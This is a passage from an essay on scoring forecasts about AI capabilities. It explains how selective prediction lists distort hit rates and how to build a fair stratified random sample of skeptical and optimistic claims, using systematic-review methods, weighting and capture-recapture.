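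The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems. That sounds much bolder than the 2054 forecast, though some of the gap may come from LEAP counting substantial help as well as full solutions. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026.

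Todd and Taylor graded forecasts about overlapping periods. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, while most of the forecasts in Taylor's sample had overestimated it. Both can be right, because Taylor collected bold statements that people had chosen to post, and most of Todd's forecasts were answers to questions that somebody else had asked.

The leaders' score also depends on the measure of error. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and Taylor marked this false. A forecaster whose predicted events always happen a year late has a hit rate of zero, but can still be closer to the truth than someone who expected them in 2054.

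Some of Todd's forecasts were not yet due when he graded them in October. Before the deadline, a record score can prove a forecast too low but not too high, so his median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue, which he thinks may be too optimistic, is still unresolved. With two months left, the distortion was probably slight. The risk was greater in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, where Cotra (2026) judged her year-end forecast much too conservative after seven weeks. She had predicted a time horizon of 24 hours at a 50% success rate, and METR had already estimated about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. She was reasonably extrapolating fast progress over the remaining ten months.

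The misses are also less independent than they look in a table. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last. It did, and forecasters who had expected the slower trend were wrong about several benchmarks at once. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or jobs by now.

The ranking of groups may not carry over to other questions either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions came from an earlier tournament with 169 participants, which covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

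### Claims that AI will still fail

Few people register predictions about what AI won't be able to do. Ajeya Cotra did so in January 2026, in a list on Planned Obsolescence that the Effective Altruism Forum republished. She named five tasks that AI would probably manage by December 31 and five harder ones that it probably wouldn't, and expected to be right about four of the five in each group. The table shows the status of her five negative claims and six from Taylor's collection as of December 5, 2026. Her entries rely mainly on the check that Planned Obsolescence published in August.

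| Who | What AI won't do, or what won't happen | Due | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Match a top player at the new game Slay the Spire 2 | End of 2026 | Standing in August; agents with purpose-built software won 6 of 10 games at the basic difficulty and 0 of 21 two levels up |
| Cotra | Organize a 100-guest wedding | End of 2026 | Standing in August, and not close |
| Cotra | Make a festival-quality film over 10 minutes long from one paragraph | End of 2026 | Standing in August; Cotra thought it might fall by the deadline |
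| Cotra | Make an excellent long text game or visual novel from one paragraph | End of 2026 | Standing in August |
| Cotra | Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | End of 2026 | The mathematics has fallen; people dispute whether AI writes well enough |
| Ben Hoffman | Solve a set of problems with using chatbots to learn languages | End of 2026 | Open, with no agreed test of "solved" |
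| Gary Marcus | Domestic robots become much more than demonstrations | End of 2026 | Standing; in August Brooks knew of no robot that could cope with ordinary homes |
| Bindu Reddy | "True AGI" that automates work arrives within 18 months | Mid-2026 to mid-2027 | Standing on any demanding definition |
| Daniel Jeffries | AI does any job a human can do | 2027 | Standing |
| Taylor Lunt | AI substantially speeds up software projects | End of 2027 | Doubtful; agents have done well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months |
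| Matthew Barnett | US growth tops 15% in a year, or the share of people in the workforce halves | 2029 | Standing |

Four of Cotra's five claims still held in August, as she expected, but five claims are too few to test her judgment. Someone whose claims of this kind hold only half the time has a 19% chance of getting at least four of five right. Among the tasks she thought AI *would* manage, models have finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It was still unclear whether an agent can organize a child's birthday party, and the two AI models that helped her grade gave conflicting answers.

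The wording of her list also changed. The forum copy from January describes one task as AI matching "a top player" at Slay the Spire 2. In August she quoted it as matching a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier. The verdict was the same under both wordings, but it might have differed if the agents had been better.

Registering predictions in advance doesn't stop an author from filling a list with safe claims. Marcus grades his own registered predictions, and by his count 16 of the 17 he was most confident about for 2025 came true. The first prediction in his *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* is that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he remarks that few people would now publicly disagree.

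A bet is a good safeguard because it needs an opponent who thinks the claim is wrong. One bet in Taylor's collection fixes nearly all of its terms in advance. If the mathematician who posts as littmath judges on December 31, 2030 that AI has produced no interesting mathematics research, one side pays $1,000, and otherwise the other side pays. The bettors left "interesting" undefined, but they chose who would define it. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so the bettor who expected no interesting research will probably lose.

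### Who picks the questions

Cotra admits in a footnote that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that this makes them easier for AI too. Companies can train a model to do a task that can be described exactly and checked quickly. Choosing such tasks therefore biases a registered list, even though its author knows none of the outcomes.

Suppose there are 200 tasks and, for each, a claim that agents won't manage it by some date. Half of the tasks are easy to specify, and agents will manage 60 of them. The other half are messy, like organizing a wedding, and agents will manage 20. So 120 of the 200 claims will hold, or 60%. An author who registers 40 claims about easily specified tasks and 5 about messy ones can expect 16 of the first group and 4 of the second to hold, which is 20 out of 45, or 44%. Claims that will hold had a 17% chance of being registered, compared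 with 31% for claims that will fail. The score is therefore 16 points too low, even though the author hid none of the registered claims and graded them all.

Benchmarks push lists further in this direction because they come with a past trend and an automatic score, which makes them convenient to forecast. They filled almost half of the survey for 2025, and no question in it asked whether AI could do an ordinary piece of office work from start to finish. Epoch AI notes that some people at AI companies are employed to raise scores on SWE-Bench Verified. Nobody seems to be employed to improve AI at everyday tasks such as organizing a birthday party. In Cotra's August check, mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts while logistics was roughly on schedule, so a list drawn mostly from mathematics would show AI further ahead of forecasts than a list drawn mostly from logistics.

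Choosing predictions because they are interesting has a similar effect. The State of AI Report favors unusual events, and the AI Forecast Ledger picks the loudest predictions. Survey respondents also choose which questions to answer. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites readers to take a new edition of the survey in which every question is optional, so each median may come from a slightly different group, probably with more specialists on the technical questions.

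An older list had a better mix. In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, including writing a high-school essay, folding laundry and playing the video game Angry Birds. By 2023, when Asterisk looked back at the survey, AI could write the essay but had not reached the other two milestones. It can now also prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, another milestone on the list. Whether it has reached the laundry milestone is less clear. Companies have filmed robots folding clothes, but the survey's standard was to work as well and as fast as a shop employee, and Brooks dismisses many home-robot demonstrations as theater on film sets.

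The survey asked when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. But a grader can usually confirm only what somebody has done, so a feasible milestone can remain unconfirmed for years because nobody has tried to reach it. For example, one milestone was to beat the best human players on new levels of Angry Birds. Models that can finish Pokémon might well manage this if a company made a serious attempt, but no company gains much from winning at Angry Birds.

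## How can a fair sample of claims that AI agents cannot do a task be built?

People who register their own predictions tend to choose tasks that are easy to specify. Someone building a scorecard can avoid this bias by collecting claims that other people have made and using a random number generator to select which ones to grade.

Suppose a compiler wants to know how often people who said in 2026 that AI agents couldn't do something were right. The population is every public English-language claim made that year that agents built on language models cannot complete a named task, or will not complete it by some date. The compiler has to find these claims, screen them, draw a sample and publish it before looking up what happened.

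### How five students sampled American pundits

*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, a 2011 study by five Hamilton College students (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues), did much the same for political predictions. It started with 22 newspaper columnists: the ten most widely read liberals, ten conservatives and two independents. It then added 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the three main Sunday talk shows between September 2007 and December 2008. Two people were on both lists, which left 56 names.

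The students drew names from this list at random. For each columnist, they read a random sample of columns, normally 20. For each television guest, they read the transcript of every appearance, or a random 20 if there were more. Two students independently coded each person's predictions, then agreed on a final list that left out untestable predictions. They ended up with 472 predictions by 26 people.

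This is far better than working from memory, because nobody picked a column for containing a famous mistake. But some of the rules could still have let outcomes affect who was included. The students counted television appearances during the same 16 months as the predictions, so a guest was more likely to qualify if their early forecasts came true and producers then invited them back. The students also replaced anyone with fewer than five testable predictions, so we can learn little from their results about people who rarely predict. And by 2011 they knew who had won the 2008 election, so when they judged whether a prediction was testable, they already knew how many of the predictions had turned out.

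Six of the 26 pundits did significantly better than a coin and four did significantly worse. For the other 16, the students wrote that they lacked the data to tell. Several of the 26 had ten or fewer predictions, and a pundit who is right 70% of the time has only a 15% chance of getting the nine out of ten needed to pass the usual statistical test. Hamilton College's announcement, *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*, reported that anyone could match most of these pundits by flipping a coin, which the data don't show.

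### Listing the sources

Medical researchers face the same problem when they try to collect every study of a treatment, and they have written detailed rules for these systematic reviews. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that a review should report, including its entry rules, sources, search terms and the number of people who screened each record. The list is meant to guide reporting, not the conduct of a review or the assessment of its quality. Someone compiling claims about AI could therefore report every item and still have a badly biased sample, but readers could see why.

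The compiler lists the sources before searching any of them.

| Type of source | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Papers | Preprint servers and journals, including journals of accounting, law and nursing |
| Columns | A fixed list of newspapers, trade magazines and newsletters |
| Podcasts | Transcripts of shows drawn at random from a podcast directory |
| Posts | Public posts on a fixed list of social media sites and forums |

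The list includes trade magazines and professional journals to capture claims from people outside the AI forums. Existing collections of failed predictions don't belong on it because their editors chose the entries by outcome.

### Search terms and entry rules

A first version of the search might look like this:

```
("AI agent*" OR "language model*" OR LLM* OR ChatGPT OR Claude OR Gemini)
   within 15 words of
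(can't OR cannot OR "unable to" OR "fail to" OR won't OR "will not"
   OR never OR "years away" OR "hopeless at" OR "still need a human")
```

In *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, Page, Moher and colleagues (2021) ask reviewers to publish every search exactly as they ran it, so that readers can spot errors. A missing search phrase can bias the sample as well as shrink it. People are more likely to write "hopeless at" in a post and "fail to" in a paper, so someone who takes all the search terms from papers will find too few posts.

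The compiler should also test the search on claims found some other way. Page, Moher and colleagues describe a review of treatments for overactive bladder in which the reviewers built their search from five studies they already knew, then checked that it found those five and three more. The three extra studies were the real test, because a search built from five studies should find those five. For the agent claims, somebody could read a few hundred random pages from the listed sources and mark the first 30 eligible claims by hand. If the search finds 24 of the 30, it probably finds between about 61% and 92% of all such claims.

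The entry rules for a claim could be:

- The speaker makes the claim personally. Somebody mocking another person's 2023 prediction doesn't count.
- It names a task that a stranger could set as a test. "Agents can't prepare a small company's annual accounts" qualifies, but "agents can't really think" doesn't.
- It is about agents that run on language models, not about robots or AI in general.
- The wording commits the speaker. "Won't" and "probably won't" qualify, while "may not" goes into a separate count of claims too vague to grade.
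- It first appeared in 2026, in English, where anyone could read or hear it.

For the rule about wording, the Hamilton students used a dictionary that rated predictive language from 1 (no chance of happening) to 5 (certain to happen), with hedges at 3. They added new words as they coded, and had found nearly all the words by the time they had coded two people's statements. A compiler could build a similar dictionary from a trial batch and stop adding words before the real screening starts.

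Some eligible claims will be impossible to grade because nobody ever tests an agent on the task, but they should stay on the list. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)*, which sets rules for an international network of medical reviewers, tells them not to exclude a study just because it reports its results in an unusable form. Dropping such studies could introduce bias, and so could dropping claims about tasks too dull for anyone to test. The compiler should report how many claims nobody could grade.

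Conditional claims should stay in the sample too. A claim that agents won't be able to run a shop unless developers improve the agents' memory no longer applies if developers do improve it. The Hamilton students similarly left out "if" predictions whose conditions hadn't been met.

### Screening without names or outcomes

Two people should decide which passages meet the rules without seeing each other's decisions. Cochrane requires this for final decisions about which studies to include, and also requires reviewers to agree in advance on how to settle disagreements. The compiler could send disputed passages to a third person.

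One person screening abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, while two people missed 3%, according to *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner and colleagues, 2020). The study had 280 people make 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts from two completed reviews. However, pairs correctly rejected only 69% of irrelevant abstracts, compared with 79% for one person, which left more papers to read in full.

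Results vary widely around averages like these. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites an earlier review in which single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0% to 58%. It also cites an analysis in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases, and another in which it changed nothing.

The screeners shouldn't know who made a claim or how it turned out. Someone else can first remove the author, outlet, publication date and any replies from each passage. Replies are especially revealing because the top one may well be from someone pointing out that the prediction failed.

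The evidence for hiding names is weak. *Blinded versus unblinded assessments of risk of bias*, by Morissette, Tricco and colleagues, covers six randomized trials of hiding details such as authors and journals from people judging the quality of medical studies. Blinded assessors gave lower scores in two trials and higher scores in one, and two trials found no difference. The sixth didn't report whether its difference was significant. The paper concludes that blinding might not be necessary, given the work it takes.

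That conclusion may not apply to AI claims. A screener who dislikes Ed Zitron could be quicker to decide that one of his correct predictions is too vague to count, and few people are likely to feel that way about a drug trial. Software can also strip the names from thousands of posts in minutes, so blinding takes much less work.

Hiding how a prediction turned out matters more here, but the six trials didn't test that. Screeners can't be completely blinded, because people who read the news will know that agents have done some of the tasks. The compiler can recruit screeners who don't follow AI and have them mark every passage whose outcome they think they know. If they accept 60% of the borderline claims they know have failed but only 40% of the other borderline claims, knowing the outcome has probably affected their decisions, and new screeners should redo the borderline cases. A language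 model could make a first pass, but its training data may include some outcomes, as with Gary Marcus's posts, so people should check a random sample of the passages it rejects.

### Removing duplicates

Cochrane tells reviewers to combine multiple reports of the same study and count the study once. If the compiler drew passages instead of distinct claims, a claim that appeared in 40 places would be about 40 times as likely to be picked as one that appeared once. Since people like to repost failures, this would bring back the selection bias that the random draw is supposed to remove.

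The compiler merges all copies of a claim before drawing the sample, and any repeated claims by the same person about the same task and deadline. The Hamilton students marked repeats but counted them anyway. Their data include 22 predictions by Hank Paulson, then Treasury secretary, and they describe many of these as identical in sentiment.

Suppose the search and screening go like this:

| Stage | Number left |
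|---|---|
| Passages found by the search | 9,000 |
| After removing copies and reposts | 6,600 |
| After screening | 1,500 |
| After merging repeats by the same person | 1,200 |

Of these 1,200 claims, 880 have a deadline and 320 don't. Page and colleagues recommend publishing counts like these for every stage and listing the claims that nearly qualified, with the reason for excluding each one. Readers can then check whether the compiler threw out inconvenient claims.

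### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample of 150 of the 880 dated claims would be fair, but if well-known people made 100 of the 880, it would include only about 17 of their claims, too few to show whether they are less accurate than others. The compiler can instead sort the claims into groups, called strata, and draw at random within each. Here the strata are based on the speaker's fame, the type of source, and whether the claim has a deadline.

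The compiler should measure how famous each person was before the claims were made, for example by counting how often a fixed set of newspapers quoted them in 2025. Undated claims need their own strata because they belong in a survival curve instead of the hit rate. Two levels of fame, four types of source, and the split between dated and undated claims make 16 strata. Some will contain only a few claims, and the compiler should merge those before drawing the sample.

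To show that the draw was honest, the compiler can publish the numbered list of all 1,200 claims and announce that next week's lottery numbers will be the starting point for the random number generator. Anyone can then repeat the draw, and the compiler can't keep redrawing until a favorite claim appears. The compiler then publishes the sample with each claim's exact wording, deadline and grading rule, and the names of the graders. This fixes the list before grading starts, as pre-registration does. Some of the January claims will already have failed before the draw, but this doesn't bias it, because the lottery numbers are unrelated to the outcomes.

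### Weighting the sample

A stratified sample deliberately includes too many claims from some groups, so the raw hit rate can mislead. The correction is to weight each claim by one divided by its inclusion probability, which is the number of claims in the population that it stands for. If claim $i$ had inclusion probability $\pi_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if it held and 0 if it failed, the estimated hit rate is

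$$\hat h=\frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

In the opening example of 200 claims, the editor noticed 5% of the claims that held and 50% of those that failed, so the list had 6 that held and 40 that failed, a hit rate of 13%. Dividing each count by the fraction noticed gives $6/0.05=120$ claims that held and $40/0.5=80$ that failed, which recovers the true hit rate of 60%.

For the sample of agent claims, the calculation might look like this:

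| Stratum (dated claims) | Claims | Drawn | Each stands for | Held | Estimated number that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known people | 100 | 50 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Others, in papers | 120 | 30 | 4 | 21 | 84 |
| Others, in columns and podcasts | 180 | 30 | 6 | 18 | 108 |
| Others, in posts | 480 | 40 | 12 | 28 | 336 |
| Total | 880 | 150 | – | 87 | 568 |

The raw hit rate is 87 out of 150, or 58%, while the weighted rate is 568 out of 880, or 65%. The raw rate is too low because a third of the sample comes from well-known people, who made only 11% of the claims and had a lower hit rate than everyone else. If the claims are unrelated, drawing so many from well-known people gives the weighted rate a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 7 for a simple random sample of 150.

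Weighting can't correct an ordinary scorecard, because nobody knows the inclusion probabilities. Suppose the editor noticed 5% of the claims that held but guesses that he noticed 10%. He would then estimate that 60 claims held and 80 failed, a hit rate of 43%. If he guessed 2.5%, the hit rate would be 75%. All three percentages seem plausible for somebody working from memory, and he can't tell which is right from the 46 claims on the list, because the evidence is in the claims he didn't notice. Weighting also can't account for claims that had no chance of getting in, because no claims on the list represent them. In the stratified sample, the compiler set the probabilities and knows them exactly, at least for claims that the search found.

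### Estimating how many claims the search missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) applied this method to literature searches in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*. They looked for randomized trials in one diabetes journal, first through a database and then by hand. The overlap suggested that there were 160 trials and that the two searches together had missed only about two.

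If one search finds $M$ claims, another finds $n$, and $m$ of the claims turn up in both, the estimated total is

$$N=\frac{Mn}{m}$$

Suppose a keyword search finds 80 claims and a page-by-page reading of the same sources finds 60, with 40 in common. The reading found half of the 80 claims from the keyword search. If it also found half of all the claims in the sources, the total is 120. The two searches together found 100 different claims, so about 20 are missing. A version of this calculation that Spoor and colleagues recommend for small samples gives almost the same total, with a 95% interval from 105 to 134.

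The compiler can use the number of missing claims to set limits on the hit rate. If 60 of the 100 known claims held and 20 claims are missing, the true rate is 50% if all the missing claims failed and about 67% if they all held.

But the estimate assumes that a claim found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. If famous claims are easy to find in both searches, the larger overlap will make the estimated total too low. Splitting the same 100 claims by fame shows how large this error can be.

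| Claims | Keyword search | Page-by-page reading | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 45 | 40 | 36 | 50 |
| Obscure | 35 | 20 | 4 | 175 |
| All, without splitting | 80 | 60 | 40 | 120 |

Estimating each group separately gives a total of 225 instead of 120, so the searches have missed about 125 claims, nearly all of them obscure. The hit rate could then be anywhere from 27% to 82%. The larger total is very uncertain because the estimate for obscure claims depends on an overlap of only four claims, and that estimate's 95% interval runs from about 50 to 250.

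A compiler who gets a result like this should keep searching, preferably in a different way, such as asking accountants and nurses to send in claims they have come across. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* tested whether medical reviewers could use a similar estimate to decide when to stop looking. For agent claims, the compiler should apply such a rule to obscure claims separately, since relying on the combined figure would mean stopping far too soon.

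### Margins of error

A random sample can still be unlucky. If 100 people each made one of the sampled claims, and 60% of the claims held, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{100}}\approx 0.096$$

or about 10 points, so the true hit rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

The margin is wider when several claims come from one person, because somebody who overestimates agents once will probably do it again. Statisticians measure this with the within-person correlation, which is 0 if knowing whether one of a person's claims held doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if they all hold or fail together. With $k$ claims per person and a correlation of $\rho$, the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}$. With ten claims from each of ten people and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is $\sqrt{2.8}$, or about 1.67, which widens the margin from about 10 points to about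 16.

| Sample, with a correlation of 0.2 | Equivalent number of independent claims | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 1 claim each | 100 | 10 points |
| 50 people, 2 claims each | 83 | 11 points |
| 20 people, 5 claims each | 56 | 13 points |
| 10 people, 10 claims each | 36 | 16 points |
| 10 people, 100 claims each | 48 | 14 points |

(With only ten people, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, and a more careful calculation gives about 19 points instead of 16.)

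In the last row, grading ten times as many claims by the same ten people reduces the margin by only about two points. Adding people reduces it much more, so the compiler should draw no more than one or two claims from each person and adjust the weights to match. The correlation of 0.2 is only a planning assumption, and the compiler can estimate the real correlation after grading.

Claims in the same document can be even more closely related. Seven of the 19 predictions by the columnist David Brooks in the Hamilton data came from a single column about financial regulation, and all seven were correct.

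No sample from a single period can average out an event that affects everyone. Donaldson and colleagues found that liberals predicted better than conservatives, which isn't surprising in a year when Democrats won heavily. Liberals still did better after the researchers removed predictions about the November election, but the researchers were reluctant to generalize beyond those 16 months. Similarly, one unexpectedly good model could refute a third of the claims from 2026, and the hit rate would then mostly reflect when that model was released.

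### Sampling optimistic claims by the same rules

To compare skeptics with optimists, the compiler needs a second sample, of claims that agents can, or by some date will, complete a named task. The compiler searches for "can" and "will" instead of "can't" and "won't", but keeps the same sources, entry rules, screeners and measure of fame. The compiler also records every answer to a question, so that reverse predictions don't drop out as they did from the dataset that AI Impacts later cleaned. If a podcast host asks five guests whether agents will be able to file a company's taxes by 2028, each of the five answers goes into one sample or the other.

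The compiler also has to judge optimistic and skeptical claims by the same standard. If agents prepare a set of accounts correctly in three attempts out of ten, an optimist will say that they can do it, and a skeptic will say that they can't. Both could be scored as correct if the optimistic claim had a lower pass mark. The compiler could set a pass mark of eight in ten for every task whose claim doesn't specify one.

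Companies that sell agents publish many claims about what their products can do, and hardly anybody is paid to publish the opposite. This makes optimistic and skeptical claims harder to compare. The companies' claims belong in their own stratum, so that readers can compare skeptical columnists with optimistic columnists rather than with vendors.

Even then, the two groups will have chosen different tasks. Optimists may mostly discuss programming while skeptics discuss planning weddings, and both could score well without disagreeing about anything. The compiler should report separate scores for tasks that both groups made predictions about with the same deadline. If there are 50 such tasks, with one claim from each side, and skeptics were right about 30, optimists were right about the other 20.

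### Cost, obscure claims and deleted posts

One could reasonably object that this is too much work. At 30 seconds per passage, two people each screening all 6,600 passages would need 110 hours in total. Grading 150 dated claims and 50 undated ones, at an hour each, would take another 200. The total of 310 hours is nearly eight weeks of full-time work, and an hour per claim may be too low. Luu estimates that he would need 30 to 60 minutes to refute the errors in the first 90 seconds of one of Zitron's talks if he had all the facts at hand, and two or three times as long if he had to look them up.

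Random sampling also saves time, since grading all 1,200 claims would take 1,200 hours. The compiler can save more by having one person screen the passages and a second person check a random sample of the rejected ones. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that using one screener cuts screening time by about 60%. A smaller sample is also fine, since 100 random claims from 100 people give a margin of error of only about 10 percentage points. The Hamilton study shows that five students can manage a project of this kind.

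Readers who think obscure claims don't matter, because nobody acted on them, can look only at the row for well-known people, whose hit rate in the example is 40%. They still need the other rows before concluding anything about skeptics in general, since the hit rate for everyone is 65%. Obscure claims are sometimes no more accurate than famous ones, but someone has to check them to find out. Luu looked at some of Zitron's less notorious predictions and judged them just as wrong as the ones people mock.

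Deleted posts are a harder problem, because people have more reason to delete a claim that failed. Suppose authors have deleted 5% of the 120 claims that held and 25% of the 80 that failed by the time the compiler searches. That leaves 114 that held and 60 that failed, so the hit rate rises from 60% to 66%. A compiler who first searches in December 2026 will miss any claims that people deleted earlier that year.

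Searching every month and saving a copy of each claim would prevent most of these losses, because a claim saved in March stays on the list even if its author deletes it in September. The compiler can also check how many of the saved posts have disappeared by the time of grading. If the deletion rates turn out to be 5% and 25%, the compiler can use them to correct for earlier months: $114/0.95=120$ and $60/0.75=80$. Posts that people delete within hours will still escape. (The public list doesn't need to name private individuals, particularly those who have deleted their posts.)

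### A checklist for an existing scorecard

A reader can use these questions to judge a scorecard that somebody else has made:

1. Which predictions is the conclusion about, and could an ordinary one have got onto the list? If only famous predictions could, the conclusion applies only to famous predictions.
2. Could a correct prediction have got in as easily as a wrong one? If not, ignore the hit rate and treat the list as a set of examples.
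3. Did the compiler choose the entries before looking up the outcomes, or draw them at random?
4. Has the compiler published the sources, the search terms and the reasons for leaving out near misses?
5. What happened to open, vague and ungradable claims? Look for a count of each.
6. Did optimists and skeptics face the same rules for splitting claims, setting pass marks and handling deadlines?
7. How many different people made the predictions? A thousand claims by ten people are worth about as much as 50 independent ones if the within-person correlation is 0.2.
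8. Can a stranger regrade an entry from its exact wording and the evidence given? Try five at random.
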